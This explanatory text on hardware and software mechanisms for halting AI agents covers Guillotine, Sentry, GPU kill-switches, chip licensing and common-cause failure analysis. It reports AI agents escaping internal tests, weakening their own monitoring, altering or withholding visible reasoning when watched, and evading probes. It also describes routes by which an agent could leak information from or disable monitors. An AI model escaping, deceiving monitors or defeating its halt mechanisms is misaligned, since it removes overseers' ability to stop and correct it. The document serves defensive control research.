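A timer can't distinguish a good task from a bad one, so a conditional halt needs a monitor that can process evidence. When the monitor and the agent run on one processor, they also share its memory, so an agent that takes over the kernel can rewrite the monitor. If the monitor has its own processor and memory, and no wiring lets the agent's processor address that memory, then no instruction the agent runs can reach the monitor, however much privilege the agent gains.

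With separate processors, the agent and its monitor also no longer share the hardware inside a processor core. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) point out in *Guillotine* that programs on one core share caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) and branch predictors (circuits that guess which instructions will come next). Privilege modes stop a program from reading another's data directly, but these shared parts can hold traces of both programs. Cached data arrives faster than data from main memory, so a program can sometimes work out what another has been doing by timing its own operations. In this way, an agent might learn when the monitor runs or even recover part of a secret key.

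Shared parts allow interference as well as leakage. A program that fills the cache or uses most of the memory bandwidth slows down everything else on the chip, including a monitor that has to react within a fixed time. Separate caches and memory prevent both problems in those parts, but either could still occur through anything the two processors share, such as a power supply or a connecting bus.

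### Copilot

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) built a monitor of this kind, Copilot, a year after Garfinkel and Rosenblum published Livewire. It ran on a plug-in card with its own processor and memory. Such cards can read a computer's main memory without going through the main processor. This feature, called direct memory access, is normally used to move data quickly, but Copilot used it to inspect the kernel.

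At regular intervals, the card computed a short fingerprint of the kernel's code and of the tables that direct system calls within the kernel. It compared each fingerprint with one from a clean kernel and reported any difference to an administrator's computer over the card's own connection. The host needed no new software, and the check did not rely on anything the host's kernel reported.

Petroni and colleagues tested the card against 12 real rootkits, which are programs that intruders install to hide their presence, often by altering the kernel. The card detected every one within 30 seconds of installation and slowed the host by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the card could catch known alterations of the kernel on a machine that an intruder fully controlled. It is weaker evidence that the card could catch intruders who prepare for it. The card can miss a change that an intruder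 makes and reverses between two inspections, and a card that reads raw memory faces the same semantic gap as a monitor in a hypervisor.

In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that software in control of a computer could make such a card's readings of memory unreliable. The software still could not tamper with the card's own processor or code, but the card could reach a wrong conclusion because it could read memory only through hardware that the host could configure.

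### Guillotine

*Guillotine* is a design for running AI models that may be trying to escape. Livewire ran its hypervisor on the same processor as the software it monitored, but Mickens and colleagues divide the machine into model cores, which run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. Each kind of core has its own caches and main memory.

The control connections run only from the hypervisor cores to the model cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power, all over buses that the model cores can't use. Another private bus lets the hypervisor core read and write the memory of a paused model core. No bus leads from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. Even if an agent controlled everything on the model cores, including their operating system, it would have no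 direct way to access the software that can stop it.

A hypervisor core can also lock the model cores' memory so that the model can't alter its program code or add more. Mickens and colleagues want this lock to prevent a model from rewriting itself into a more capable one. The company's agent, which writes and runs code as part of its job, could still run new scripts in an interpreter, because the lock covers only code that the processor executes directly and an interpreted script counts as data.

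A model must do more than compute to be useful, so the model cores need a way to send requests to the hypervisor cores. To use a disk or the network, the model writes a request into memory that both sides can reach and then interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the device itself and leaves the result in the shared memory. A circuit limits how often the model can interrupt, because a flood of requests could otherwise overload the hypervisor core, much as OpenAI's monitoring program overloaded its control planes in December 2024.

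The model still influences the hypervisor through the requests it writes, and a flaw in the code that reads them could undo the separation. Mickens and colleagues want engineers to keep this code small and prove mathematically that it is free of common errors, as researchers have done for a few small kernels. The hypervisor can be simpler than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to divide a processor among several programs.

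Physical switches and a control console sit above the chips. The console is an administrator's machine with dedicated connections to the hypervisor cores. The design has six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to restore the model, besides the administrators' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model sends and receives data under the usual checks | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, records more of them, or both | New settings |
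| Severed | The model loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores keep their power | Restored connections to devices |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnected cables and a restart |
| Decapitation | As for offline, but the switches damage the cables | New cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores and the equipment around them | New equipment |

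The severed level is stricter than cutting a server's network connection because it also cuts off the disks. A script that was deleting local files would lose access to them, while investigators could still examine the model's memory. At the offline level, that memory loses power, and any evidence in it is probably lost. Decapitation prevents automatic restarts, because an orchestrator cannot replace a damaged cable.

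The software hypervisor can move the system to a stricter isolation level but never to a looser one. The console can do both, but three of its seven administrators must agree to tighten the isolation and five must agree to relax it. If each administrator independently has a 50% chance of answering an urgent call, at least three will answer 77% of the time and at least five will answer 23% of the time, so a stop is much easier to arrange than a restart. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers partly because a model might persuade some of the administrators. It would have to win over five of the seven either to relax the isolation or to block the votes for tightening it.

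The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side's heartbeat stops. Unlike a program monitored by an ordinary watchdog, the model sends none of these signals, so it can't keep itself running just by operating normally. If the model crashed a hypervisor core, it would halt itself, which one-sided dependence permits.

Guillotine is a proposal that requires a new kind of chip. It is unclear how fast it would run, because models do most of their work on AI chips, and a model core can use those chips only by sending requests through a hypervisor core. Guillotine also offers no protection against a model that runs on ordinary servers, so Mickens and colleagues call for laws that would require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine machines.

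The design leaves a larger gap in the misbehaviour detector, which decides when something is wrong. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box that receives observations and returns a verdict, and they include it in the trusted computing base. The hypervisor could supply it with everything in the model's memory, far more than the harness's logs contain, but Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that people can't directly understand the vast sets of numbers that make up a model. The design would make a stop order very hard for the model to resist once somebody had reason to give one.

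### Sentry

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced Sentry, a product with some of the same features, on 28 September 2026. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a network processor that can run its own software). According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry operates from an isolated layer of hardware, where it governs agents' requests for access, monitors what they do and contains threats. It is an optional part of a platform that also includes OpenShell, software that confines agents on the server itself.

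According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, one of NVIDIA's system designs puts BlueField-4 between an agent and its model. Sentry can therefore withhold the model's output, as Control Room does, without running on the agent's or the model's processor. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* adds that Sentry can keep working after an agent has left its software sandbox or taken over the host.

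The card's position determines what it can stop. In the running example, the model and the harness are on one server, so their exchanges never reach the network. A BlueField card on that server could cut the agent off from other machines, but Sentry would no longer be on the path to the model.

NVIDIA says Sentry quarantines an agent in milliseconds, Infosecurity Magazine reports. That is much faster than Control Room's 35 seconds, but the speed helps only with violations that Sentry can recognise immediately, such as a request to a forbidden service. Hardwareluxx notes that operators can add specialised AI models to look for less obvious deviations, and that it is still unclear whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity.

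BlueField-4 is still programmable. It runs control software on its own Arm processor cores, and operators send it new policies through an out-of-band port, according to NVIDIA's description of a related network management system. The server's operating system can't access those management functions. This is a strong barrier against an agent on the server, but the card's security still depends on software updates, correct settings and administrators' passwords. Companies need the card to be programmable because they can't buy a new one every time an agent gets a new task.

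### Switches inside the AI chip

A network card can't stop a computation that doesn't use the network. Forzani's (2026) Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, instead puts the actuator inside the GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on. An external monitor intervenes by sending a 64-byte trigger. A small circuit in the GPU monitors data on its way to memory, recognises the trigger, checks that it is genuine, and then disables or slows the chip's computing. Neither the operating system nor the model can see the circuit's connection to the memory bus.

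The check uses a secret key stored on the chip and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing an old trigger. It takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 millionths of a second on a chip running at one billion cycles per second. The circuit would occupy less than one millionth of the chip's area. Forzani tested it on two GPU designs in circuit simulation, where it accepted genuine triggers and rejected repeated ones. Simulation can show that the logic is right but not how well a manufactured chip would resist physical tampering.

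The chip runs normally until a trigger arrives, so a lost trigger leaves the agent running. Delivery is therefore the design's weak point, because the bytes have to reach the GPU's memory by a route that may include software on the host. Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary sentences, which a language model has to process before the circuit can receive the bytes. Forzani found that both the sentences and the decoding could be distinguished from normal use. Even if they couldn't, the halt would depend on the computation it is supposed to stop.

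Hardware can also slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) designed a circuit that removes some of the memory banks a GPU's cores share, so the cores get data more slowly. A slower agent gives people more time to respond, but it can still delete a database.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, reverses the default, so that the chip stops unless someone keeps authorising it. The design scatters thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each controls some simple but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and works in four steps:

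1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block disables the part of the chip it controls.

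The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵ even after 36 trillion licences, so old licences are practically useless.

Petrie uses so many blocks because an attacker usually has to find only one way in, whereas here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip.

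Petrie is mainly concerned with people who have stolen or smuggled large numbers of chips and can physically alter them in places where no stop command could reach, rather than with an agent on the company's server. Requiring fresh licences solves that problem because nobody has to find the chips. But it would be slow to stop a misbehaving agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work, and a chip with a fresh licence could keep running an agent for about as long.

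A licence that counts operations has an advantage over one that expires at a set time, because an agent can't extend it by tampering with a clock. But an idle chip that stays on keeps its allowance indefinitely. The licence also covers the chip rather than the job, so withdrawing it stops every program on the chip, and granting it allows harmful programs as well as harmless ones. Petrie suggests licences for particular models or workloads as future work.

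*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares Petrie's scattered blocks with two alternatives for measuring and limiting a chip's use. One puts a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and everything else. This is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and its effect on performance is unknown. The other uses performance counters that AI chips already have. It is the cheapest of the three but also the weakest, because the counters are accessible to firmware and were designed for finding faults.

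Ansari rates this class of mechanisms as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and then another four years for wide deployment. Physical tampering is one reason for caution. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge for chip licensing. An operator who owns the chips and keeps them in a guarded building has less to fear from tampering, but also less need for scattered blocks, because they can cut the power.

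### Who controls the gate

Each of these designs has a gate that somebody can open to let computation or data through. An operator choosing among them should care more about who controls the gate than about where it is.

Suppose the company installs a BlueField card and then has the agent help administer its network, with a login that can change the card's policies. The agent could use that login to loosen its own restrictions without attacking the card. A SIGKILL from an account that only two engineers can use might serve the company better. If the agent has no administrator privileges and can't exploit kernel flaws, it may have less influence over that signal than over the card. OpenAI's coding agents weakened monitoring during routine engineering, and a separate processor would not have prevented this if the agents also maintained the processor's software.

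Whoever holds the private keys controls Petrie's chips. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. The design's scope does not include choosing those parties, though Petrie mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement. Guillotine's votes serve the same purpose as this signing rule, but within one organisation.

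Where the gate runs still matters, because an agent that controls that machine can ignore any rule about who may open the gate. Separate hardware makes it possible to keep the agent out, but it doesn't determine who else has access. With Sentry, NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them, while the operator writes the policies. The card's separate processor doesn't protect against a flaw in NVIDIA's design or a careless policy written by the operator.

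### Authenticating the command

A gate that people open remotely has to reject forged commands. A forged licence or server permission could keep a dangerous agent running. A forged trigger for Forzani's circuit could cause disruption, and if the same kind of message can also restore the chip, a forger could reverse a real halt.

A mechanical switch avoids this problem because its wire carries only one command, and an intruder has to reach the wire or the switch. Guillotine's dedicated connections between the console and the hypervisor cores share some of this advantage. Cryptography is essential when a command travels over a channel that other people or programs can write to, such as the internet for licences or the memory bus for Forzani's triggers.

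The halt then depends on algorithms that may not stay secure. One threat Petrie considers is an attacker forging valid licences by exploiting a weakness in an algorithm, possibly with a quantum computer. Cryptographers developed post-quantum standards to resist attacks by quantum computers.

Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which are not among the post-quantum standards. Forzani uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a method in which sender and receiver share a secret key. A serious weakness in either method would be hard to repair in hardware. Engineers can replace an algorithm in Control Room's software with an update, but a public key and its checking circuit stay in Petrie's chip for the chip's lifetime, so neither an agent nor the operator can change the circuit.

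Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures, and others a shared secret key. Because a chip can't work without most of its blocks, breaking one algorithm wouldn't be enough to run the chip if only a minority of the blocks used that algorithm.

Some blocks could do without cryptographic algorithms. Each would contain 10,000 secret random bits, and the authoriser would keep a copy. For each monthly licence, the block would request 50 of these bits, chosen at random. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half the total. Someone who had recorded every licence would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block took one second to check each guess, trying them all would take about a year. This is weak by the standards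 of modern cryptography, but it doesn't depend on any mathematical problem staying hard to solve.

### What each separation removes

The table compares the four kinds of separation when the target system is software. A person with tools and access to the machine could defeat some of them more easily than software could.

| Separation | Influence it removes | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
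| Power relay with its own control wire | The target can't block the stop by controlling its processor, kernel or memory | The relay, the absence of other power sources, and the person or circuit that gives the order |
| Timer with its own clock | The target can't delay the halt by slowing or stopping its own clock. If the operator sends the signals, it also can't do so by continuing to run | The timer and its settings, the sender of the signals, and the reset line or relay |
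| Coprocessor, such as Copilot's card, Guillotine's hypervisor cores or Sentry's BlueField-4 | The target can't use its own privileges to alter the monitor. Without shared caches, it also loses a source of leaks | The coprocessor's software and administrators, its view of the target, the detector, and its means of stopping the target |
| Embedded block, as in Petrie's design | Software can't route essential operations around the block or run for long without a licence | The chip's designers and manufacturer, the cryptography, the holders of the keys, and their judgement about when to stop issuing licences |

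## Shared causes of failure and what a second safeguard is worth

An operator who can't fully trust any one halt mechanism can install two. The company in the running example might fit a power relay to the agent's server and move the model to another server behind a permission check like Control Room's. If each mechanism fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in ten thousand. But if some event can disable both, the second mechanism adds much less protection.

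This is the danger of common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that safety engineers have studied them for almost five decades without settling on a definition. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines them as failures in which one or more events make separate channels fail at the same time, so that the whole system fails. Each of the company's two mechanisms would be a channel.

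A shared cause of failure has two parts, a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is what goes wrong, such as an engineer's mistaken idea of how to set a timeout. The coupling factor is whatever lets it affect both mechanisms, such as having the same engineer configure both. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared hardware, software, staff, procedures and location among the coupling factors. An operator can address the root cause by training the engineer better, or the coupling factor by having someone else configure the second mechanism.

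### Hidden faults and the value of a second mechanism

A halt mechanism is idle most of the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months. For example, a relay whose contacts have stuck together appears to work until someone tries to open it. Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, in which they operate the mechanism at regular intervals.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and staff test the mechanism every T hours and repair it at once. After t hours, the probability that it has failed is about λt, provided λt is small. This probability climbs from 0 to λT between tests, so its average is

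λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret this average as both the fraction of time the mechanism is out of order and the probability that it fails when needed.

With two independent mechanisms, the probability that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², which averages

(λT)²/3

This is somewhat more than the square of λT/2, because both mechanisms are most likely to be broken during the same period, shortly before the next test.

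Now suppose that a fraction β of each mechanism's failures disables the other one too. These failures behave like those of a single mechanism with a rate of βλ, so they add

βλT/2

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the standard's full formulas, which also count repair time and the faults that equipment detects by itself. If both are set to zero, the full formulas reduce to the ones above, except that (λT)²/3 is multiplied by (1 − β)², because only the unshared failures can coincide by chance. This factor makes little difference when β is small.

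In this example, λ is one fault per million hours (about one in 114 years), tests are yearly (T = 8,760 hours), and β is 10%.

| Arrangement | Average probability of being out of order | Expected time out of order per year | Improvement over one mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 0.0044 | 38 hours | None |
| Two, fully independent | 0.000026 | 13 minutes | About 170-fold |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared | 0.00046 | 4 hours | About 10-fold |
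| Three, with 10% of failures shared | 0.00044 | 3.8 hours | About 10-fold |

Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, writes the formula for two mechanisms in a way that explains these results. If U is the unavailability of one mechanism, the unavailability of two is about 4U²/3 + βU. Dividing U by this gives the improvement:

1/(β + 4U/3)

The improvement cannot exceed 1/β, however reliable each mechanism is. When β is 10%, the limit is 10, and the pair in the table nearly reaches it. Adding a third mechanism would save only about 11 minutes a year, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every mechanism. Cutting β to 5% would save almost two hours.

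β is hard to estimate. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) checked such assumptions against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. A standard data handbook had assumed 5% to 7% for the main types of equipment. The review suggested 11% for pressure safety valves, 20% for fire dampers and values in between for the rest. At 20%, the second mechanism in the example brings only a fivefold improvement. The results varied greatly between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment. An average from oil platforms is therefore a poor guide to a data centre, though it does suggest that engineers tend to underestimate β.

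Tests can also miss faults. The 61508 Association calculates that a typical industrial shutdown function reduces risk by a factor of 717 if every test is perfect, but by only 295 under more realistic assumptions. For example, a test that closes a valve without checking for leaks may find 85% of the valve's dangerous faults. The rest remain until someone replaces or fully overhauls the valve. Similarly, the company could test its permission check every month by halting a harmless job and never learn that the check fails when the network is overloaded.

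Repairs can do more harm than the faults. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, with the same λ and T as above, staff disconnect both channels for a month to repair one. If the plant keeps running, this adds 0.00146 to the unavailability, more than 50 times the 0.000026 that two independent channels would otherwise have. Stopping the plant during the repair avoids this increase. For the company, the equivalent is halting the agent whenever its halt mechanisms are under repair.

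### Programs written separately

These formulas suit parts that wear out, but software faults are mistakes that were there from the start. Two copies of one program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same input, so a second copy doesn't protect against them. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. They hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

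Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 journal paper. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

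Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the evidence was far stronger than that level required.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

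Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the development process was casual and the testing was inadequate. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA studies had never tested for statistical independence. One study had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. That study used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and its team included one of the critics.

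Using separate versions still reduced failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never said it was useless. On average, a single program failed in 0.07% of cases and a majority of three failed in 0.004%, roughly an 18-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Both this experiment and the NASA study used small programs, so the size of the gain in a large system is uncertain.

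Better experiments can't establish whether failures are independent at the reliability the most demanding uses require. Aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and one machine would need over 100,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for assuming it are too weak.

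### Rules that require separation

Regulators of dangerous plants have responded to shared causes mostly with design rules. The US criteria for nuclear power plants (eCFR) count several failures with a single cause as one failure, so a designer can't treat the loss of two pumps in the same flood as two unlikely events. The protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, must keep working after any single failure in this sense.

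Under Criterion 22, events that could affect several channels of a reactor's protection system at once, including earthquakes, accidents, maintenance and testing, must not disable the protection unless the designer can justify the result on some other defined basis. Designers must also make the system diverse as far as is practical, for example by building channels that work on different principles. A separate criterion applies this to the actuators, requiring two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles, one of which must use control rods.

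Criterion 24 requires the protection system to be separate from the control system, which operates the reactor from minute to minute. The two may share some components, but if a shared component fails or is out of service, the remaining protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Suppose the company's agent and both of its halt mechanisms use one login server. To satisfy a rule like criterion 24, the company would have to show that both mechanisms still work with the login server down.

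The process industry follows a similar principle. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a storage tank whose control system regulates filling. If that system fails, the tank may overflow, so the plant has a separate safety system with its own level sensor, controller and shutdown valve. Norwegian petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between such barriers, according to Hauge and colleagues.

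### Triton and Deepwater Horizon

Separate equipment can still fail together, and one intruder can compromise both parts. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware that researchers later named Triton. The controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the process, and each had three processors that checked one another. The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led investigators to the intrusion.

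The controllers failed closed, as their designers intended. But running the same program on three processors protects against a broken processor, not against someone who can replace the program. The safety system's separation also failed to keep out people who had first broken into the plant's other networks.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the faults were accidental and nobody knew about them. On 20 April 2010, a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and began a spill of more than 4 million barrels of oil. The last defence was a blowout preventer on the seabed with a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Two identical control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each close the ram automatically if the rig lost contact with them.

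The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, a wiring error had drained a battery and disabled the unit. The yellow pod had a different wiring error and a different battery failure, but these happened to cancel out, so it could probably still operate the ram (WorkBoat, *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*). The board also found that nobody had tested the device properly (Borenstein, 2014, *Board faults key device in BP oil spill*). Better tests might have revealed the faults in time to fix them.

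The well blew out anyway. The drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre inside the preventer, so the ram could not cut through it, according to Business Insurance (2014). Duplicating the pods had protected the signal to the ram, but both pods operated the same ram, so any failure of the ram disabled both. The company would repeat this mistake if it built two monitors on separate servers and had both send their stop orders to one small program on the agent's server.

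### Corrupted tools and AI-written safeguards

Two halt mechanisms may also share the tools used to build them, such as the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, argued that a corrupted compiler can produce an unsafe program from clean source code.

In Thompson's argument, an attacker first alters a compiler so that it recognises the source code of a login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the alteration. Programmers use each version of the compiler to compile the next, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new version. Finally, the attacker deletes the alterations from the compiler's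 source code. The source code of both programs is then clean, but each compiler still adds the alterations to the next. He concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people from code they did not write entirely themselves.

If the company compiles both of its halt mechanisms with one compiler, a corruption of this kind could reach both, even if different teams wrote them. David A. Wheeler developed a defence in the 2000s. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and compilation is exactly repeatable, the final result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. A corruption escapes this check only if the second compiler contains it too, so the defence also depends on the two compilers having no shared cause of corruption.

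AI models now write much of their developers' code, which may include code for the harness, the monitor and the permission check that are supposed to halt them. This puts a model in a position like that of Thompson's compiler, except that the model writes readable source code, so a reviewer can in principle find a flaw. But there may be too much code for people to read closely, and a reviewer that is a copy of the same model may miss the first copy's mistakes.

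Thompson's argument assumes an attacker, but a model could also weaken both safeguards by mistake. If it gets wrong how a clock behaves after a restart, for example, it may build the same error into two timers that the company counts as separate. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program now that language models have made programs easy to write. If one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect independent mistakes than with Knight and Leveson's 27 students, who were different people. Versions from different companies' models might differ more, though those models are trained on much of the same text.

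The company can limit this risk by keeping the halt mechanism small enough for people to read in full, and by having people who didn't work on the agent write or check it. The power relay has an advantage here because it may contain no code.

### Why β understates an adversary

Engineers estimate β from accidental failures, such as those caused by wear, corrosion and mistakes, which occur regardless of how many safeguards they disable. A β of 10% means that nine in ten of these failures disable only one mechanism. An adversary, whether a person or an agent trying to avoid a halt, gains nothing from disabling only one, so it will look for failures that disable both, however rare they are in the maintenance records.

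If one administrator's password can switch off both the relay and the permission check, and an agent has a 1% chance of obtaining it, the probability that neither mechanism works when the agent misbehaves is at least 0.01. That is more than 20 times the 0.00046 in the example, and higher than the 0.0044 for a single mechanism that can fail only by accident. Monthly tests would reduce the probability of accidental failure about twelvefold, but they would not reduce the risk from the password, because both mechanisms would pass every test until the agent used it.

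The formulas also assume that the need for a halt arises at a time unrelated to the faults. An adversary breaks this assumption by disabling the mechanisms just before doing whatever would have caused the halt. A low figure from the formulas is therefore good evidence about faults such as stuck relays and dead batteries, but almost no evidence about whether the mechanisms would stop an agent that tries to keep running.

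Diversity still helps against an adversary if it removes the routes of attack that the safeguards share. If only a hand switch in a locked room controls the relay, and a separate team with its own accounts runs the permission server, no single password would let the agent defeat both. The agent also couldn't reach the relay through software alone.

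## When an external halt is never triggered

Suppose the company installs the equipment correctly. A relay with its own control wire can cut the power to the agent's server, the only switch is in a locked room, and staff test it every month. The relay still does nothing until somebody orders a shutdown, and that person needs a reason to order it.

In July 2026, nobody at OpenAI was alerted in time when agents escaped from the company's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had software that watched its models for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. More than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Without an alert, even a halt mechanism on completely separate hardware would have gone unused during that time.

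### Evidence the agent writes and evidence it causes

Nearly all evidence about an agent's behaviour originates with the agent, but some of it is much easier to falsify than the rest. The agent writes the harness's log, its answers and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), so it can falsify them just by writing something different. Its behaviour also affects measurements that it does not write, such as a network switch's count of the data passing through it or a meter's reading of the server's power. To falsify these, the agent has to behave differently or break into the equipment that records them.

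| Evidence | What records it | Trustworthiness | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness | Low if the agent can edit the harness or its files | Anything the harness doesn't record |
| Chain of thought | The model | Uncertain, because the model may not reason openly | Reasoning the model doesn't write out |
| Commands to other systems | The system that receives them, such as the database | High if the agent can't alter that system's records | Why the agent gave the command |
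| Network traffic | A switch or firewall outside the server | High for destinations and volumes | The content, if it is encrypted |
| Power draw | A meter on the cable | Very high, because computation takes energy | What the computation was for |

A meter reveals little about what the agent is doing, so the company can't replace the log with one, but it can compare the two. If the log shows the agent idle from midnight to six and the meter shows its chips at full load, something is wrong with the log. Diario TI reports that for sensitive work, the last stage of OpenAI's monitoring checks an agent's transcript against network logs and other measurements before it alerts a person.

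A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought may detect a plan before the agent carries it out, which no meter can do. But the chain of thought is becoming less dependable. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test how well GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could control its visible reasoning. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra altered it as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

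The researchers had asked for the changes, so the 60.9% measures the ability to make them, not the tendency to make them unasked. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as Sol. It may have behaved better or concealed more, and it is harder to tell which because its reasoning provides weaker evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in this way.

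Commands are more reliable evidence than reasoning, because an agent can hide its reason for deleting a database but still has to send the command that deletes it. This may be why, as Forkast reports, monitoring actions alone worked better on Astra than on Sol even as Astra's reasoning became harder to read. The drawback is that the evidence arrives only with the act, or just before it if the monitor can hold the command back.

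Researchers have also tried reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The agent produces these but doesn't write them for anyone to read. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that a simple probe (a small classifier trained on activations) predicted unsafe answers significantly better than people or language models that read the chain of thought. The probe could often do so before the model finished reasoning.

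But a probe may depend on an internal conflict between a model's goals and its statements. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained one model to be openly hostile and another to treat its harmful behaviour as virtuous. Probes tend to miss the second kind, which has no such conflict. Haralambiev also proves that when a model's beliefs are complex enough, no probe that runs in a reasonable time can detect this kind of misalignment much better than chance. Like the results on self-reference, the proof concerns specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

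### How much the monitors catch

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on each one ten times. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20. The other 12 must each have been caught between one and nine times, so the average detection rate for a single try was between 23% and 47%. This rate is more relevant than the 50% of attacks caught at least once in ten tries, because an agent that attacks a real company faces the monitor only once.

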